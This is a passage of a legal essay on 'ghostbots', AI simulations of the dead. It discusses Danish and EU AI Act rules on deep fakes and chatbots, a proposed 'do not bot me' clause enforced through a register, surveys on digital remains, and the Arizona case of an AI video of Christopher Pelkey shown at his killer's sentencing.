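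The version of the bill introduced in 2025 gave the right to heirs or other successors after death. The right lasted ten years, and they could renew it for up to 70 years in total only if they kept making authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. This condition poorly serves someone who wanted no replica at all, because heirs who respected that wish would have no public use to show, and after ten years they would lose the power to stop other people's replicas.

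Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, through a change to copyright law. Anyone, famous or not, could object if someone publicly shared a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. But because the proposal covers only public sharing, it would not stop a family from using a ghostbot privately.

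### The draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 52 of the draft required chatbots to make clear that they were machines, and required anyone using AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content was artificial. Harbinja and colleagues thought the definition of a deepfake "certainly seems to cover ghostbots".

Harbinja and colleagues doubted that requiring a warning would achieve much. The draft Act's heaviest duties applied only to "high-risk" AI, which did not include deepfakes or chatbots. Makers of high-risk AI would have to certify that they had followed technical standards meant to make it safe, fair and non-discriminatory. Harbinja and colleagues thought such standards would be better than warnings, which do not oblige anyone to take care in making the product. They also acknowledged the opposite argument, that existing laws against fraud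 and abuse were enough and a warning would add little or nothing.

Harbinja, Edwards and McVey also had doubts about enforcement. They wrote that the EU's existing rule requiring senders to label unsolicited commercial email had been poorly enforced, though they gave no figures. They expected even less effort against ghostbots on servers outside the EU.

### Whether the final definition covers the dead

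The labelling rules are now in article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The draft had much the same wording.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject a narrow reading of "existing" person that would exclude the dead. They say it is enough for the content to resemble someone who exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, and their examples include "digital replicas of real or deceased actors". Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, a law firm's commentary, notes that some in the technology industry had hoped for a narrower definition.

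The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them, but their reading of "existing" is probably right about the dead. The definition also covers existing "events", and most events are over by the time anyone sees a video of them, so the word can hardly mean only what exists today. A fake recording of a dead politician can also mislead voters as easily as one of a living politician. Taken literally, though, the Commission's reading would exclude little except dragons and flying humans, so it may go too far with people who never existed.

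The requirement that content falsely appear authentic is a bigger obstacle. Whether content meets it depends on the context and the audience's expectations. A stranger who came across the Jobs podcast online could easily take it for a real interview. A widow who pays for a simulation of her husband's voice knows that he is dead and that the recording is artificial. If she is the only foreseeable listener, the recording may not be a deep fake, but the same audio could become one if the company used it in an advertisement.

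The definition mentions only images, audio and video, so it clearly excludes text-only ghostbots. The word "certainly" in "Governing Ghostbots" is therefore too strong. The definition covers a convincing public video of a dead person but may not cover a private voice simulation.

### The rule for chatbots

A different part of article 50 covers ghostbots that hold conversations, including in text. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

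The European Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those with almost no doubt, and does not allow it for systems open to a general public that includes vulnerable people such as children. A company may therefore not be able to rely on it just because its customers know that the person being simulated is dead. For most chatbots, one prominent notice at the start is likely to be enough, but the Commission also expects periodic reminders where users may be distressed or become emotionally attached. It gives AI companions as an example, and ghostbots for the bereaved seem to fit this description.

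Reminders may help someone who gets confused, but they are less likely to prevent dependence. Some of the people Li and Lan interviewed relied on a bot they knew was a simulation.

The rule may not cover simple systems, because it applies only to AI and the guidelines exclude basic rule-based replies. HereAfter AI, which seems to match questions to recorded stories, might therefore not have to tell users anything under article 50.

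### Private bots and enforcement

The Act also exempts people from the duty to label deep fakes when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives the example of someone making deep fakes of their household members, and extends the exemption to deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. Neither the widow nor her husband's friend would have to label a video of him.

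The companies that supply the tools must still mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks may help platforms identify a ghostbot video, but a relative watching it may not see them. A friend who released a chatbot to the public under his own name might also count as a provider, and would then have to tell its users that it was AI.

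Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so enforcement does not depend on heirs as it does in New York. Companies based elsewhere must also comply if they offer their systems in the EU.

The practical problem Harbinja and colleagues raised remains, though their comparison with spam fits some ghostbots better than others. Spammers can hide their identity and keep changing addresses. A company that sells subscriptions to the bereaved needs a name, a payment system and some kind of reputation, so it is easier to find and fine. Free bots from anonymous developers abroad are much more like spam.

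### Why labels do not help people who wanted no ghostbot

Even perfect enforcement would only produce accurate labels, which protect the people who see or talk to a ghostbot by telling them what it is. Labels may also protect the dead person's reputation a little, since people are less likely to believe he made a remark if they know it is artificial.

The husband may have objected to being simulated at all, or to anyone feeding his private messages into a machine. Both have already happened by the time his widow reads "You are interacting with an AI system". She learns nothing new from the label, since she knew the bot was AI when she ordered it, and the label appears whether or not he agreed to be simulated.

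The European Commission says that labelling an unlawful deep fake does not make it lawful. Anyone who publishes one must also respect data protection law and any rights people have over their image or voice. But the guidelines apply data protection only to living people, and leave image and voice rights to other laws. In a country whose law gives the dead no such rights, a company could simulate the husband against his wishes and still comply fully with article 50 if it labelled the bot correctly.

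## The "do not bot me" clause and whether it could work

Most of the laws described so far leave it to heirs, who may themselves want a ghostbot, to object to one. Harbinja and colleagues propose making a person's express request not to become a ghostbot legally binding. The person could put the request in an ordinary will or in a digital will, a platform setting such as Google's Inactive Account Manager that records what should happen to an account after death. Only "prevailing evidence of contrary public interest" would override the request.

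To enforce the clause, Harbinja, Edwards and McVey suggest a searchable register. A commercial provider would have to check it before making a bot to order, and could face civil or even criminal penalties for ignoring a refusal. Platforms could carry out some wishes automatically. If a user had asked Facebook to delete everything, the company could start as soon as it received proof of death, before anyone administering the estate could override the request. In theory, platforms could also follow more detailed instructions, such as sending the data to a particular person or charity.

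The proposal rests on autonomy and on a shift in what the public wants. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey argue that nobody should be subjected to "forced immortality", meaning having to "live on" against their will. They cite Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who suggest that this may violate the autonomy of the living, especially when companies profit from the person's image.

"Governing Ghostbots" sets out the clause in a few hundred words and leaves many questions open, including who would run the register and who could sue a provider. It also counts Deep Nostalgia's silent, blinking photographs as ghostbots in one place but describes ghostbots as interactive in another, so a law would have to specify whether a refusal also covers simulations that aren't interactive.

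### From organ donation to a veto

Edwards and Harbinja considered an idea similar to the clause in 2013. If the marine in their example could have given Yahoo a binding "standing notice" to erase his emails after his death, his family would have had to respect it. Edwards and Harbinja thought European data protection law was highly unlikely ever to allow such a binding notice.

In the same article, Edwards and Harbinja used organ donation to show how the wishes of the living can prevail over those of the dead. In England, a donor's consent was legally sufficient, but hospitals generally let the family refuse. They reported that families had overridden the dead person's wishes in around 45% of cases. Scotland changed its law in 2006 so that relatives could not veto a clear wish to donate, but Edwards and Harbinja attributed this mainly to a shortage of organs. This precedent is discouraging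 for the clause, because patients waiting for transplants had a strong interest in donors' wishes being followed, while no comparable group benefits when a company doesn't build a chatbot of a stranger.

Edwards and Harbinja also saw how much depends on the default. If Google automatically deleted accounts at death, users who wanted to leave their data behind would have to say so. But Google's tool appeared to do nothing unless users changed the settings, so those who wanted privacy after death had to ask for it.

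In *Chatbots that resurrect the dead*, a comment piece prompted by a Microsoft patent for such a chatbot, Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2021) suggested applying the UK's opt-out rule for organ donation to data after death. Like organs, a person's data would be treated as donated unless they had objected while alive. They hoped that donated data could help save lives, but did not say whether building a chatbot would be a permitted use.

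The 2023 clause is more specific about ghostbots, but it still requires people to act. Someone who says nothing can be simulated, subject to other laws.

### What people want and what they do

Most people will probably say nothing. Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack found that people say they want to protect or delete their data after death but don't use the settings that would do it, a pattern known as the posthumous privacy paradox. Others would like to share their data but secure it so well that their families can't get in. Morse and Birnhack's chapter *Digital Remains*, which draws on a national survey of Israelis, reports widely varying views on who should have access.

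*Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK* (Harbinja, Morse and Edwards, 2025), a survey of 1,766 adults, found much the same pattern. Respondents wanted control, but few knew about or used the existing tools. Lawyers may not be much help, since *Post-mortem privacy and digital legacy* (Harbinja, McVey and Edwards, 2024), a qualitative study, found an "overwhelming lack of awareness" among practitioners as well as users.

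This is reasonable evidence that people want control, but it doesn't show that public wishes have changed. The UK survey was the first of its kind in the country, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Wanting control over an email account is also different from refusing a ghostbot. The 2023 article's only example of someone refusing one is a tweet by the American writer Colette Shade, who responded to an avatar service called Re;memory by saying she was writing a will to stop anyone doing this to her.

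### People who leave no instructions

Other scholars would reverse the default. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, argue that a simulation is acceptable only if the person stated their intent before death and whoever will use it agrees. They also report that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would ideally require the dead person's explicit consent but, without it, would let the next of kin give permission.

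A strict consent rule would protect people who never thought about the matter, but it would also rule out nearly every simulation of someone who has already died. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made an AI version of him, at first to hear his voice again and later to campaign for gun control. He could hardly have left instructions about it. The "do not bot me" clause would allow this simulation. But because the clause gives only the dead person a veto, it would do nothing for the parents of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, who were outraged when fans made an avatar of him without asking them.

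Consent has another weakness, because nobody can know in advance what a bot will say. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) examines the technological, social, philosophical, legal and regulatory uncertainties around simulations of the dead. In its invented example, Anne Clark spends her last years supplying journals, recordings and interviews for a bot of herself. She still can't foresee its answers, since language models can vary their replies and make things up. A refusal is easier to respect because it doesn't depend on predicting what the bot would say.

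Harbinja is now co-leading a European Law Institute project to write a model law on digital inheritance. Green reports in *Who owns our digital afterlife?* that assets such as cryptocurrency would pass to heirs like other property. Personal remains, which Harbinja defines to include ghostbots, would not, because she thinks inheriting them would be like commodifying a person. The dead person's decision would come first, but if they made none, their heirs would get access.

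This default could give heirs the material for a ghostbot whenever someone dies without leaving instructions. It also fits poorly with Harbinja's own research, in which most people were willing to give some access to those they trusted, who were not necessarily their heirs. The EU has no power over succession or property law, so each country would have to adopt those parts of the model itself.

Harbinja is also the sole author of *Governing Digital Immortality* (2026), a book on AI, deadbots and the law that was still in press in March 2026. Her University of Birmingham staff profile presents "Governing Ghostbots" as the start of this work.

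### Enforcing a wish in a will

Courts are also reluctant to enforce personal wishes in wills that don't concern burial or cremation. Edwards and Harbinja mentioned legacies that restrict the heir, such as "£1,000 to my wife so long as she never remarries". They thought a court might treat a request to delete emails as another personal wish and ignore it. A footnote in the 2023 article mentions the problem, but the case it cites, *Ilott v The Blue Cross*, was about an adult daughter's claim for money from her mother's estate, not cremation.

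A clause written into an English will today might therefore achieve little by itself. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey want the law to change, and a legislature could make this one kind of personal wish binding, as Scotland did for organ donation. Until then, people could try leaving money to a relative on condition that the relative never makes a ghostbot. A court might uphold this condition, since it restricts the heir much less than a ban on remarriage. But if the relative broke the condition, probably only someone who stood to receive the money instead would have a reason to complain.

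The executor may be no more reliable, since he or she may well be an heir. Even a neutral executor has duties to the heirs, and Edwards and Harbinja foresaw "impossible choices" between those duties and the wishes of the deceased. They suggested that data protection authorities in Europe could represent the dead, and that an American court might appoint a special representative.

A public authority would be a better enforcer than the executor because it has no stake in the inheritance, but the UK's data protection regulator would need new powers to act for the dead. Ofcom, the communications regulator, confirmed in 2024 that online safety law can apply to "virtual clones" of the dead on services where users share content. But Kozlovski and colleagues explain that Ofcom doesn't control what data went into the underlying model. With criminal penalties, a relative wouldn't need to sue, though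 somebody would still have to find out about the bot and report it.

### What a register could reach

A register would work best against companies that specialise in simulating particular people, because they have to know who the customer wants simulated. Voluntary tools already existed when Harbinja and colleagues wrote, but none was widely known. One of them, Source+, aimed to let people refuse the use of their work or likeness in AI training. A legal duty to check a register would improve on these voluntary tools.

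The clause would be much harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A widow can paste her husband's messages into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to reply as he would. The company may not know that he was a real person, let alone which of the many people with his name he was. Checking every such request against a list of the dead would be intrusive, and she could avoid the check by changing his name or running a downloadable model at home.

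Companies that supply AI models to other businesses could enforce some refusals. OpenAI temporarily cut off GPT-3 access for Project December, a service that simulates the dead, because of concerns about imitating real people without explicit consent. Project December later returned with its own models.

How much this gap matters depends on what the husband objected to. A register could help him a great deal if he didn't want a company making money from his personality, but it would help much less if he didn't want his wife talking to an imitation of him.

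### Automatic deletion

Deleting the data before anyone can use it avoids some of these difficulties. But Harbinja and colleagues say their scheme needs a shared electronic system for recognising death certificates from different countries, and platforms do not have one. It is also unclear what should happen if a digital will contradicts an ordinary one.

Mistakes in automatic deletion would be hard to undo. A forged death certificate could destroy a living person's entire archive, and by 2013 Facebook had received hoax reports that living users were dead. Locking the account for a few months before deleting it would reduce the risk, provided that heirs could not copy the contents in the meantime.

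Deletion can also remove too much and still not prevent a ghostbot. The widow would lose family photographs along with the data for a bot, and some people who object only to being simulated would not want that. Every message her husband sent her would still be on her phone, and could be used to build a bot.

### History and free expression

Edwards and Harbinja thought freedom of expression was perhaps the strongest argument against post-mortem privacy in Europe, since such privacy might leave gaps in archives and the historical record. Franz Kafka told his literary executor, Max Brod, to burn all his writings unread. Brod disobeyed, which is why people can read *The Trial* and *The Castle*. The novelist Terry Pratchett's wish to have his unfinished work destroyed was carried out when a steamroller crushed the hard disk that held it.

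"Governing Ghostbots" uses the two writers to show that some people want a veto over what happens after their death. But both wanted their work destroyed, a much more drastic request than not to be imitated. A "do not bot me" clause would have left *The Trial* in print and prevented only a simulated Kafka. The free-expression objection therefore applies much more strongly to automatic deletion than to the clause.

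The clause could still restrict some valuable speech. A politician might use it to prevent posthumous satire, or an artist to prevent a museum exhibit like the deepfake Salvador Dalí that takes selfies with visitors. New York and California list exceptions for satire and commentary in their replica laws, but the clause has only an undefined public interest test. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey point out that people raised similar fears about the right to be forgotten, and "the sky does not seem to have fallen". This is somewhat reassuring, but a living person can explain why they want something forgotten, while a dead person may have left only one line in a will. People who use the clause should probably record their reasons too.

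### The AI statement of Christopher Pelkey

A recent Arizona case can test the clause. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey during a confrontation at a red light, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to decide what to say at Horcasitas's 2025 sentencing. According to The Copper Courier, she wrote a script for an AI-generated video of her brother instead. Arizona lets victims give impact statements in any digital format.

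Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last. It began with a statement that it was an AI recreation, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* (2025). The simulated Pelkey said he believed in forgiveness, and that in another life he and Horcasitas "probably could have been friends". Judge Todd Lang said, "I love that AI", and thought the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, a year more than prosecutors had sought, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

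Nothing suggests that Pelkey had left instructions about AI, so the clause would not have applied. If he had refused in advance, a register that only commercial providers must consult might not have stopped his family, who made the video themselves. They also had a sympathetic reason. Wales explained at a Harvard event that she had feared the judge would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). The family might have argued that the public interest in hearing from victims outweighed his refusal. But a court could at least check a register before allowing such a video, so a refusal would be easier to enforce there than in a private home.

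On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the genuine footage in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented Wales's imagined words as her brother's. Disclosing that the video was artificial did not solve this. The ruling protected Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing, so any protection for Pelkey was incidental, much as it was for Sahar Daftary in the Facebook case.

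After the ruling, Wales said, "Chris' sentiment does not change" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). She said at Harvard that she had left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say and had deliberately not made him forgive Horcasitas, but the judge still heard "obvious forgiveness". Pelkey's prior consent would probably not have saved the sentence, because the words would still have been his sister's.
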